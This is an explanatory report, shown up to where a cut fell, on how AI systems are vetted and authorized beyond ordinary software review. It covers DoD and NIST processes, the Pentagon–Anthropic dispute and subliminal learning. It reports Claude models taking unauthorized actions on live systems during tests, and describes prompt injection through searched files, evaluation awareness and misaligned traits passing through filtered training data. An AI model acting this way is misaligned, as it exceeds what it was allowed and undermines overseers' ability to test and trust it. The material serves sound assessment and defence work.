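# Approving AI systems: software security review and the assessment of what a system can learn, infer, retain and influence

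## What software review checks, and what changes when behaviour is learned

Most large organisations vet software before staff may install it. Software vetting means reviewing a program's code, components, configuration, data flows and supplier against stated requirements. *Vetting the Security of Mobile Applications* (Ogata, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual division of labour. Testing tools produce reports, a security analyst uses them to recommend accepting or refusing the program, and a senior official decides, weighing cost and need as well as security. In US federal agencies, the formal version of that decision is called an authority to operate.

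This procedure suits AI systems poorly because the behaviour of a chatbot or a transcription tool comes mostly from data and only partly from instructions that a programmer wrote. A reviewer can read every line of the program and still not know how it will respond. Approvers therefore also need behavioural risk assessment, which means judging a system by what it does under varied and hostile conditions and by the harm that behaviour could cause where people use it. Risk assessment of any kind has two stages, identifying the hazards and then evaluating how likely and how severe each one is (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*).

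Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also points out that security work protects a system from hostile surroundings, while safety work prevents the system from harming what is around it. A program that resists every intruder can still do damage when it works as its makers intended.

### How a review produces evidence about a program

Every check needs something to check the software against. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), another NIST document, gives some options: a coding standard, a security policy, a list of common weaknesses, or the software's own specification, which is a written statement of what the system must and must not do.

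Specifications are hard to get right even for simple machines. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), gives the example of a rule that no vehicle shall pass a red traffic light. The rule fails when the signal is broken or a police officer waves traffic through. If the specifier forgot those cases, even a conventional system will do something nobody expected. But engineers can then trace the behaviour back to the wrong or missing requirement, which is a large part of why ordinary software can be reviewed.

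Reviewers have several ways to compare a program with its requirements, and each yields a different sort of evidence.

- **Code review** means that a person other than the author reads the code. It is slow, so Black and colleagues suggest focusing it on small pieces, typically under 100 lines, that an analysis of likely threats has marked as risky. The reader brings a pointed question, such as whether the software demands authorization when it should.
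- **Automated scanning** applies a tool that reasons about the code without running it. A scanner can name the file and line of a suspected flaw, and it can find a password that a programmer left in the code, which running the program would seldom reveal. It also raises false alarms, and it is weak on login and access-control problems.
- **A component inventory** lists the outside libraries in a program and matches them against databases of known vulnerabilities. The tool cannot identify a library that its database lacks, and a clean result can go stale whenever somebody reports a new flaw.
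- **A penetration test** sets skilled people to defeat the system's security features, as an attacker would. If they get in, they have proved that a hole exists. If they don't, the organisation knows only that these people, under these constraints, found none.

Conventional software review examines a program's behaviour as well as its code, so testing behaviour is not unique to AI assessment. Black and colleagues' proposed minimum standard includes running the program on cases drawn from the specification, rerunning tests that caught earlier bugs, and "fuzzing", in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Ogata and colleagues use the term "behavioral testing" for checks that would catch a flashlight app reading the phone's contact list.

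Access to the code helps testers decide where to test. In an example from Black and colleagues, a program must handle up to a million items, and the programmer decided to store 100 or fewer in one way and larger numbers in another. The specification does not mention 100, but a tester who has seen the code knows to try 99, 100 and 101.

None of these checks provides certainty. Black and colleagues want tests to execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but add that even very high coverage guarantees little. Ogata and colleagues describe fully understanding software behaviour as one of computer science's classic impossible problems. The difference between ordinary programs and AI is therefore one of degree, although it is large.

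### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A toy spam filter might give an email two points for each mention of the word "prize", subtract three if the sender is in the address book, and block anything that scores above one. The two and the minus three are weights, which are numbers that determine how the filter responds. A programmer could choose them by hand, but in machine learning, training sets them. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores an email whose correct label the developer already knows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of emails, the weights stop changing much.

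Developers build a large language model by the same basic procedure, using billions of weights and training the model to predict the next piece of text. They then train it further to give the sorts of answers they want. The program that runs the finished model consists largely of multiplication and addition, and it would run equally well with other weights but give quite different answers. According to Khlaaf, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Static analysis and formal proof, which give engineers confidence in ordinary code, therefore do not carry over to the model itself. Black and colleagues list machine-learning code among the software that needs specialised testing, but their guidelines do not cover that testing.

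Anyone can read the spam filter's weights, because each one has a single meaning. A language model's weights are harder to read, because a single internal unit contributes to many unrelated patterns, depending on the context. Even after researchers re-express the weights as links between recognisable concepts, some strong links join concepts that never occur together in practice. A reviewer could mistake such a link for a rule, although it is useless or harmful to the model's performance. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, examines these links closely in a one-layer model trained for the purpose, which is far smaller than any commercial product.

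Anthropic's staff write of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, front page). Researchers at two companies have scaled back their attempts to find out in full. Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Some of that work is already useful. Anthropic runs monitors that draw on a model's internal activity, though Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. At the end of 2026, an approver can get hints from a model's internals, but they cannot replace source code as a basis for review.

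Learned behaviour is harder to repair as well as harder to inspect. When a fuzzer crashes an ordinary program, the developer saves the input, traces the execution to the faulty line and fixes it. A model has no such line to fix. Its developer can retrain it, but NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, warns that changes during training may fundamentally alter how a system performs. The framework also lists difficulty in "determining what to test" among the ways AI differs from traditional software.

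### Four questions about a meeting assistant

Suppose a company wants to approve a meeting assistant that joins and transcribes calls, searches the company's files, and sends email on behalf of staff. A conventional review would be useful but would leave four questions partly unanswered.

The company needs to know what behaviour the assistant has learned from data, before or after approval, and what new information it can infer from what people have supplied. It also needs to know what the assistant retains, whether in weights, stored memory, search indexes or the provider's logs. Finally, it needs to know what the assistant can influence, either by acting through its tools and permissions or by changing what people believe and do. No official standard prescribes these four headings, but they are a useful way to group the gaps in software review.

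| | What a software review would establish | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Learn** | Which model and version the product uses, who supplies it, and whether the settings let the supplier train on the company's calls | Which habits training produced, such as garbling some accents or dropping objections from summaries |
| **Infer** | Which files, calendars and recordings the assistant can open, and on whose behalf | What it can work out by combining them |
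| **Retain** | Where transcripts, indexes and logs sit, who can open them, and when the system deletes them | Whether wording from the calls survives in the weights of a model that someone trained on them |
| **Influence** | Which accounts it can send from, which addresses it can reach, and whether a person must confirm | Which emails it will send, whose instructions it will follow, and how its summaries will sway decisions |

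When a system's behaviour is learned, its approval can go out of date as the model changes. Ogata and colleagues already warn that an update can force analysts to treat an app as entirely new software. The supplier of a hosted model can replace the weights on its own servers without changing the program on the company's laptops, so a reviewer who compares the installed files before and after will find no difference.

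Access rules control which records a user can open, but not what an assistant infers from them. Suppose a manager who is allowed to see the team's calendars and transcripts asks the assistant who is likely to resign. It names an employee who has stopped volunteering for next year's projects and has blocked out three Friday mornings. The manager was entitled to open all those records, so the access controls worked as specified. But the conclusion is new, concerns something the employee told nobody, and may be false.

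The line between what software review can and can't check is clearer for retention than for learning, inference or influence. An engineer can delete a transcript and its search index entry, then check that both are gone. If the supplier has trained a model on that transcript, anything the model retained from it is not stored in a database row that the engineer can delete.

The gap between what a system is permitted to do and what it does is widest for influence. Ogata and colleagues discuss a calendar app that may legitimately send data over the network to keep several devices in step. They advise that if the user has asked only for the day's appointments and the app sends something unrelated, the tester might investigate what it is sending and why. That check works because the range of right responses to the request is narrow. If a user asks the meeting assistant to follow up with everyone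 after a call, the same permission covers both a polite reminder and a message that attaches the internal price list. The instruction may also come from someone outside the staff. A file that the assistant searches could contain text that the model treats as a command (a prompt injection). The resulting email would leave through a valid account, so a penetration test that looked only for ways around the access controls would miss it.

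### How much a clean test run proves

The approver cannot settle these matters from the code or the weights, so they have to test the system and count how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a tester runs the assistant through 300 meetings, checks each time whether it sent company material to an outsider without being asked, and finds that it never did.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, just under 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean run less likely. A tester who sees 300 clean trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the general rule, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the upper bound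 on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

That is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to roughly 1.6%. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and "under one in a million" takes three million. The IET guide therefore doubts that testing alone can demonstrate even the failure rates in existing safety standards.

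Reviewers have to consider the likelihood and severity of failures together, because 1,000 leaked salary files do far more harm than 1,000 misspelt names.

Tests of ordinary software also leave gaps between test cases, but Black and colleagues note that static analysis of the code can add assurance there. No comparable analysis exists yet for models, so assessing them depends far more on tests.

Test results are good evidence only if several assumptions hold. The trials must be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 300. The tester must be able to recognise a failure. Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use, which is probably the assumption that fails most often. A company that tests its assistant on sales calls and then lets managers use it in disciplinary hearings has learned little about how it will behave in the hearings. Khlaaf proposes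 borrowing the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. Evidence that a car drives safely on a highway in clear weather does not cover city streets, and on this view an evaluation of a general-purpose model with no stated domain is close to meaningless.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that requests are drawn at random from ordinary use. They search for a request that fails and then repeat it, so an average failure rate gives no protection against them.

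The system may also behave differently under test. Security testers have long faced this problem. Ogata and colleagues report that malicious apps increasingly detect the simulated phones that testers use and change their behaviour to escape notice. Programmers built this into the apps deliberately, but the worry with AI models is that something similar can arise from training. Developers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". If it is, adding more trials of the same kind will shrink the 3/*n* bound without making it more trustworthy.

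### The ordinary software around a model

AI products still need code review. Most of the meeting assistant, for example, is ordinary software: login pages, databases, the connection to the mail server, and the settings that control which folders it may search. Any of these can fail in the usual ways, and a fault in one can affect the model's behaviour. Khlaaf cites research in which a coding error that produced an invalid number led to uncontrolled acceleration.

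Incidents reported in the summer of 2026 show both sorts of fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three cases, first reported on July 30, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as the tests required, and they reached the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured, which is the kind of error a conventional configuration review is designed to find. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration review would not have flagged the connection. Anthropic attributed the incidents both to a failure of operational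 security and to the models' own conduct, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

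## US federal authorization: extending a software security process to AI

US federal agencies use NIST's Risk Management Framework to grant a system an authority to operate, in which a senior official accepts the system's risk in writing. The framework's steps help agencies comply with the main federal law on information security. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War, is extending this process to AI instead of building a separate one. The result gives a fairly good picture of how much of an AI system's assessment software review can handle.

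*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows one hypothetical system through the whole process. The system is a commercial swarm of AI-guided drones that Air Force, Army and Navy units all want. Carroll built the scenario from official documents, testimony and the experience of people who do this work. The scenario is good evidence of where projects get stuck but weaker evidence of how often they do.

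### One drone swarm's route to a signature

An authorization covers a system in use for a particular mission, including the people and procedures around it, so approval of the same software elsewhere doesn't automatically carry over. The swarm's program manager first has to find an authorizing official whose remit covers at least one of the intended users, and no single directory lists them all. At least one real program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year at this stage. The swarm also handles raw intelligence, so it needs a second authorization from the intelligence agencies.

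After these preparations, the program's first formal task is to set the system's impact level. It records what types of information the system will hold and how much harm would follow if somebody stole, altered or blocked them. The swarm's developers need an unclassified copy of the system for testing, and sensitive unclassified data can fall under level 4 or the more demanding level 5. The choice depends on whether the copy counts as a "national security system", and the manager has to guess because there is no clear guidance. The manager picks level 5, because moving up halfway through would disrupt the project more than overprotecting the copy from the start.

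Next the program selects its controls, which are individual security requirements such as giving each account only the access it needs. NIST's catalogue holds more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to the swarm. The security plan lists the chosen controls and any departures from the standard set. The manager proposes to meet the most critical controls first and add the rest in stages. The official refuses, fearing that the program will stop spending on security once it has approval.

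The contractor then implements the controls and gathers evidence: scan results, access policies and written descriptions of procedures. A program can save a lot of work by designing its software for a platform that the government has already authorized, since the platform may satisfy over 80% of the controls. Carroll doubts that drones operating in the field fit such platforms. The swarm's package describes the system as it was when the contractor compiled the package, so it may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

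An assessor spends one to two weeks reading the documents, interviewing staff and checking that the configuration matches the paperwork, then reports which controls work. This step is harder for a system that contains a model, because the assessor has no experience of AI-enabled systems and some of the usual documents are meaningless for a model or impossible to produce. The engineers spend weeks improvising substitutes.

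Outside contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk. The official decides from the package, which includes a dated list of promised fixes for known weaknesses. In Carroll's story, the package waits for months and then comes back because it lacks a document that nobody had clearly asked for. The authorization, once signed, lasts one year instead of the maximum three because the program's funding is guaranteed for only a year.

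After authorization, the program has to monitor its controls for as long as the system runs and produce logs, repeat scans and records of changes. The drones soon need updates. The manager must report "significant" changes for review, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. The manager can either install the updates and seek approval afterwards, or leave the operators without them for months.

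### Slow, repetitive and sometimes shallow

Carroll found no government benchmarks, public or internal, for how long authorization takes. Program managers measure from the contract award, while authorizing officials measure from when they receive a complete package. The closest available data come from one cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. Timelines ran as long as 36 months, and more than half the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to document portals. The sample is too limited to support an average, but it suggests that much of the delay has little to do with examining software.

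The complaint about duplication is easier to substantiate, because duplication follows from how the government divides authority. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different forms and preferences. Officials are supposed to reuse one another's assessments, a practice called reciprocity. In the drone story, an Army official reviews the Air Force package for nearly identical use, dislikes its format and assessment method, and declines to approve the system, so the manager assembles a new package. Refusing was the safer choice for officials because they are legally responsible for breaches and, until recently, no rule made them responsible for delay.

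Delaying authorization can also do harm, because a software vulnerability remains open while its patch awaits approval. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while fixes for known software problems awaited authorization. This is one person's judgement, reported without enough detail to check.

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires deadlines, an appeal route, written reasons for delays and reports to Congress twice a year. The Pentagon had announced its own overhaul in September 2025, based on automation and continuous monitoring. An older reform may matter more for AI. In 2018 an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run obtained approval for its development pipeline instead of for each release, so it could immediately release any update that passed the pipeline's checks.

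Under this continuous authorization, the official trusts the tests rather than the product. Approval of a retrained model depends almost entirely on those tests, so a pipeline that handles software updates well could release a worse model just as quickly.

Carroll also thinks much of the review is shallow. Assessment ranges from a full physical audit to a verbal approval over the phone. Assessors who lack the right expertise complete checklists without understanding the risks, which Carroll calls "compliance theater". For AI, the two complaints are hard to resolve together, because testing a model's behaviour properly would add work to a process that already takes too long.

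### The Pentagon authorizes the infrastructure and assesses the model

The second version of the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, July 2025) gives advice on applying existing rules, and every AI system still needs an authorization.

DoD divides an AI system into two parts. The infrastructure, meaning the hardware, cloud services and software that host the model, goes through the full process and receives an authority to operate. The model does not need its own authority to operate and goes through a lighter procedure, Assess Only, whose results the team adds to the infrastructure's package. For the swarm, the flight computers and control software would need authorization, while the model that recognises vehicles in video would come with a file of evidence. That file should cover the model's origin, training and software components, and the results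 of scans and tests.

This arrangement saves time because a team that adds a model to an approved system typically does not need a new authorization, although the authorizing official can require one and DoD says a change in risk should trigger one. This default is sensible for ordinary components but less so for AI, because a new model can change what the system does more than any other replacement part can, and someone has to recognise the change in risk before it can trigger a new authorization.

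The guide also separates security from performance. DoD writes that "Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance", but that performance figures should inform their decisions. Expectations about performance are in a separate set of documents, the Responsible AI Toolkit, so officials receive test results without a pass mark. DoD concedes that there is not yet a single answer to what evidence is sufficient, and tells teams to work out with their official what they must prove at each stage. Given how much officials already differ over ordinary controls, this will probably produce the same inconsistency for models.

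### NIST's overlays are still unfinished

NIST is working on the same problem for organisations in general by developing AI overlays. An overlay adapts the control catalogue to a particular technology by adding controls, changing their wording or explaining how to apply them. Use of the AI overlays is voluntary. NIST originally aimed to publish a draft of one early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

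In January 2026, NIST (2026) instead circulated an outline as a discussion draft. It covered predictive AI, the kind that forecasts equipment failures or ranks job applicants. NIST planned to release formal drafts of an introduction and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents would follow in that order, and NIST would finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed.

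An executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST has renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. As of October 20, the newest draft on the project page was still the January outline. A company trying to approve the meeting assistant described earlier would want the volumes on generative AI and agents, but the page has no draft of either.

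The outline's eleven worked examples show how much NIST expects to change. Five of the eleven controls are already in the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which the overlay assumes an organisation has adopted. NIST proposes no change to the wording of the requirements, but adds explanatory discussion to each. For vulnerability scanning, it also suggests when to scan, including after significant changes to a model.

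The list of attacks behind the overlays is also changing. NIST matched its sample controls to a 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning. On November 9, 2026, it released a new draft catalogue that concentrates on attacks against agents, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026). NIST will probably have to redo some of the matching before it publishes the overlays.

### What the controls require under the four questions

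Neither organisation arranges its controls by what a system can learn, infer, retain and influence. Sorting them that way shows uneven coverage.

| | DoD's guide | NIST's outline | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learn** | Vet data sources, detect tampering, set conditions for retraining, decide when learning stops | Analyse how configuration changes affect behaviour; hold back models that miss chosen quality metrics | Which unwanted habits arise from untampered data |
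| **Infer** | Consider the risk of combining information; re-examine the sensitivity of outputs | Candidate controls on consent and on the purposes for which personal data may be used | What permitted users can get the model to conclude from permitted records |
| **Retain** | Encrypt stored data; at disposal, destroy data, weights and test results | Test whether attackers can extract training data; consider mathematical privacy protection | How much a given model has memorised, and how much is acceptable |
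| **Influence** | Limit privileges, filter outputs, agree on connections to other systems, keep people responsible | Give services and agents separate identities with minimal rights | Which permitted actions the system will take, and how it sways people |

Most of the requirements on learning concern sabotage. DoD describes an attacker who alters training data so that a hidden fault stays dormant until a chosen input activates it. Checking where data came from and whether anybody has changed it is a reasonable defence against this, but it won't catch a fault in data that everyone handled properly. One of NIST's two sample uses is a system that screens résumés and updates itself after each round of interviews and hires. If the interviewers have long marked down people with career gaps, the system learns their prejudice even though the records are authentic and the access controls hold. NIST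 warns that small changes can introduce bias and wants the impact analysis to cover model behaviour, but it has not said what test would reveal a prejudice learned this way.

Inference is one of the two questions that the controls barely address. The gap is easy to miss because DoD's list of threats includes "inference attacks", in which an outsider studies a model's answers to learn something about the model or its training data, such as whether a certain person's record was in it. The harder problem is a legitimate user who asks the system to infer something about other people, like the manager who asked the meeting assistant who might resign.

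DoD comes closest to addressing this problem when it tells teams to consider the risk of aggregating information. It also recommends that they re-examine a system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, in case the system belongs at a different impact level. If the swarm's software combined fuel orders, leave dates and weather forecasts, each harmless on its own, the result might reveal when an operation would start. The output would then need more protection than any of the inputs. A review every one to three years is a slow way to discover this, and it addresses secrecy better than false or intrusive conclusions about individuals.

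To reduce duplication, Carroll proposes that AI agents collect security assessments from across the government so that officials can reuse them. But an agent that can read all the assessments can also piece together the government's weaknesses. Carroll wants to try the agents on unclassified, low-impact systems first and would permanently exclude nuclear command systems.

Retention is covered better, partly because security staff are already familiar with storage and deletion. DoD requires teams to dispose of a model's weights when they retire a system. NIST proposes testing whether an attacker can extract training data from a deployed model, and notes that such attacks succeed more often when the attacker already knows part of the text. It lets the organisation decide how often to test. It is also considering differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one person's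 record can affect a result. Following this advice would give an approver some evidence of what the model retained.

The second neglected question is how the system influences things, particularly people. The controls cover permissions thoroughly. NIST's draft, for example, calls for separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring agents, so that a fault in one does not expose the others. Limiting permissions reduces the worst that can happen, and may well be the most useful single measure here, but an approver still cannot tell which of the permitted actions the system will choose. The controls also provide no way to measure whether a commander who sees the swarm's target list stops checking it. DoD relies on human responsibility for the system's use as a further safeguard, which is weaker if the machine's output shapes the human's judgement.

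In one sample control, NIST wants input systems to detect hidden commands much as existing tools catch SQL injection, where an attacker types database instructions into a form. This works reasonably well when commands have a grammar that a program can recognise, as they do in the predictive systems the outline covers. A language model receives both instructions and data as ordinary sentences, so the coming volumes on generative AI and agents will need a different technique.

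### Is the existing review enough?

NIST argues for keeping the current process. Its *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page written under the project's earlier name, describes the agency's controls as a common foundation for managing AI risk with methods similar to those for any software. The security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers it runs on. Many organisations already have staff who know the control catalogue, and they can change or add controls when a technology needs it. A separate AI approval would also make the drone program wait for another review.

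Carroll gives evidence against this. Judging a model's training data and decision boundaries takes completely different skills from those needed for an authorization package. Assessors already struggle with established technology, and some ask for documents on physical hardware when a program's cloud system has none to describe. Overworked officials tend to treat a complete, familiar-looking package as a sign of quality. They may therefore look less favorably on a safe model whose developers cannot supply the familiar documents, and approve a dangerous one with tidy paperwork.

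The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the catalogue has room for behavioural evidence. Under the control on quality metrics, for example, NIST expects organisations not to deploy models that miss their metrics, but lets them choose the metrics and the thresholds. One agency could run thousands of realistic trials under hostile conditions while another reported average accuracy on an easy test set, and both could mark the control as satisfied. The existing process can therefore accommodate evidence about AI, but it gives too little guidance on what that evidence should be. At the end of 2026, an approver who relies on it alone will know much more about the system around a model than about the model itself.

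Carroll proposes to stop treating every control as a checklist item. Once a system meets a published set of critical controls, automated AI "red teams" would attack it continuously, with human specialists checking their work. This would produce evidence about the system's behaviour, and updates would not have to wait for an annual review. Carroll acknowledges that people may trust the automated testers too much. A tester built to find break-ins also may not detect that a drone has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck, unless someone defines that as a failure and makes the red team look for it.

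Smaller buyers are less able to fill the gap themselves. Suppose a school district with one reviewer is choosing a tutoring chatbot. The district can use a security questionnaire to find out whether the supplier encrypts pupils' records and who can open them. It can use a contract to forbid the supplier to train on pupils' conversations and to set a date for deleting them. Both are still worth having when the product contains a model. But neither shows whether the chatbot will do a pupil's homework for her, guess from her messages that her parents are separating, or give a confident wrong answer about medicine. The district could try a few dozen such conversations, which would catch frequent failures but miss rare ones. To find the rare ones, it would depend on tests by the supplier or a larger body.

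### When the supplier is the risk

Buyers who cannot tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights must put more trust in whoever trained it. Federal security already includes supplier review. DoD tells teams to seek products free of adversary influence, and its guide covers compromised hardware, poisoned data and tampered commercial software. In 2026, DoD used supply-chain powers against an American AI developer after a dispute about how the military could use its models.

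Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

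The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to consider continued integration of Claude a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different legal powers.

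A military customer has a technical reason to be concerned about a supplier's influence over its own models, because the supplier's training shapes what a model will refuse to do. Tests can show whether the current model carries out a given task, but the next version may behave differently. A military unit that depended on the model would be in trouble if it discovered such a change in the middle of an operation. From the department's perspective, waiting for proof of bad intent could mean acting only after the damage was done.

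Every AI developer has this ability because it comes with training a model, so a reviewer cannot use it alone to tell a risky supplier from a safe one. The reviewer needs some further reason to expect that the supplier will use its influence against the customer, and the parties disagree over what reason the law requires. The department could also reduce the risk without excluding anyone, for example by running a fixed copy of the weights on its own computers and testing each replacement before accepting it. This would guard against sudden changes, but not against limits already trained into the copy.

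On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. These are the losing party's arguments, but CCIA, an industry association, shares part of the concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

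On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) treated the rehearing request as undecided. Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

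## Subliminal learning: training data that passes inspection and still transmits a trait

DoD and NIST controls on training data guard mainly against sabotage, and they work best when close inspection can reveal a fault. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case where close inspection does not help. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to name owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

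The set-up resembles distillation, a common practice in which developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), because a small student is cheaper to run. An unwanted trait in the teacher could therefore spread through data that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They gave each teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love a certain animal and think about it all the time. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers and filtered out any reply that contained anything else. Each teacher generated 30,000 replies, and 10,000 of those that passed the filter became training data. The researchers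 fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on this data (fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset). They then asked the student neutral questions, such as which animal it liked best.

A control student received the same training, but its numbers came from a copy of the model with no instruction to love anything, so any difference between the two students must come from the teacher's preference rather than from training on numbers.

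The largest effect that van der Weijden and colleagues describe was a preference for Trump. With Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, the control student named him in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favored him did so in about 78%. Animal preferences generally moved less, and students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Ministral 8B, a French model, hardly changed.

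Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the trait. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that in filtered owl data, five tokens (words or fragments of words and numbers) in each sequence accounted for about two-thirds of the measurable difference between a biased and a neutral model.

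In addition to teachers with a harmless preference for owls, Cloud and colleagues used misaligned teachers, meaning models disposed to behave harmfully against their developers' intentions. The misaligned teachers' students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press summary. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1.

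### Why a small step leads towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared starting point matters. As restated in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem is that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the argument that needs only a little algebra.

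Let θ₀ be the weights both models start from, and let *d* be the small change the teacher's own training made to them.

1. Pick any input. The teacher's output on it differs from the original model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table showing how strongly each output responds to each weight.
2. The student still has the original weights, so the gap between its output and the teacher's is also *Jd*.
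3. Training closes a gap by shifting each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. With squared error, the student's step is η*JᵀJd*, where η is the step size.
4. To check the direction, multiply the step by *d*. The result is η|*Jd*|², and a square cannot be negative.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or does not move if the teacher's change has no effect on that output. This holds even when the input is unrelated to the trait.

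Suppose a model has just two weights, *a* and *b*. Its answers about numbers depend on *a* + *b*, and its answers about animals depend on *a* alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *a* by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. The student is trained to match that rise, but the data doesn't show which weight caused it, so training raises both by 0.05. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, but its *a* has also moved halfway to the teacher's, which slightly increases its preference for owls. If the student had started from unrelated weights, its *J* would differ from the teacher's, and the product in step 4 would no longer have to be a square.

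Li and colleagues study an example of this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that are not used to read digits. A teacher network learns to read digits, and a student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then reads digits much better than chance, although its training included no digit images or labels.

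The theorem covers one training step, and real training takes thousands. It also assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for that case. The instruction shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and a student trained on the resulting numbers acquires a similar shift. Cancelling the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all the effect. For four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the shift did not change the model's preferences, and no preference transferred to the student. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the numbers seldom transmit the trait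 to an unrelated student.

### How fragile is the effect?

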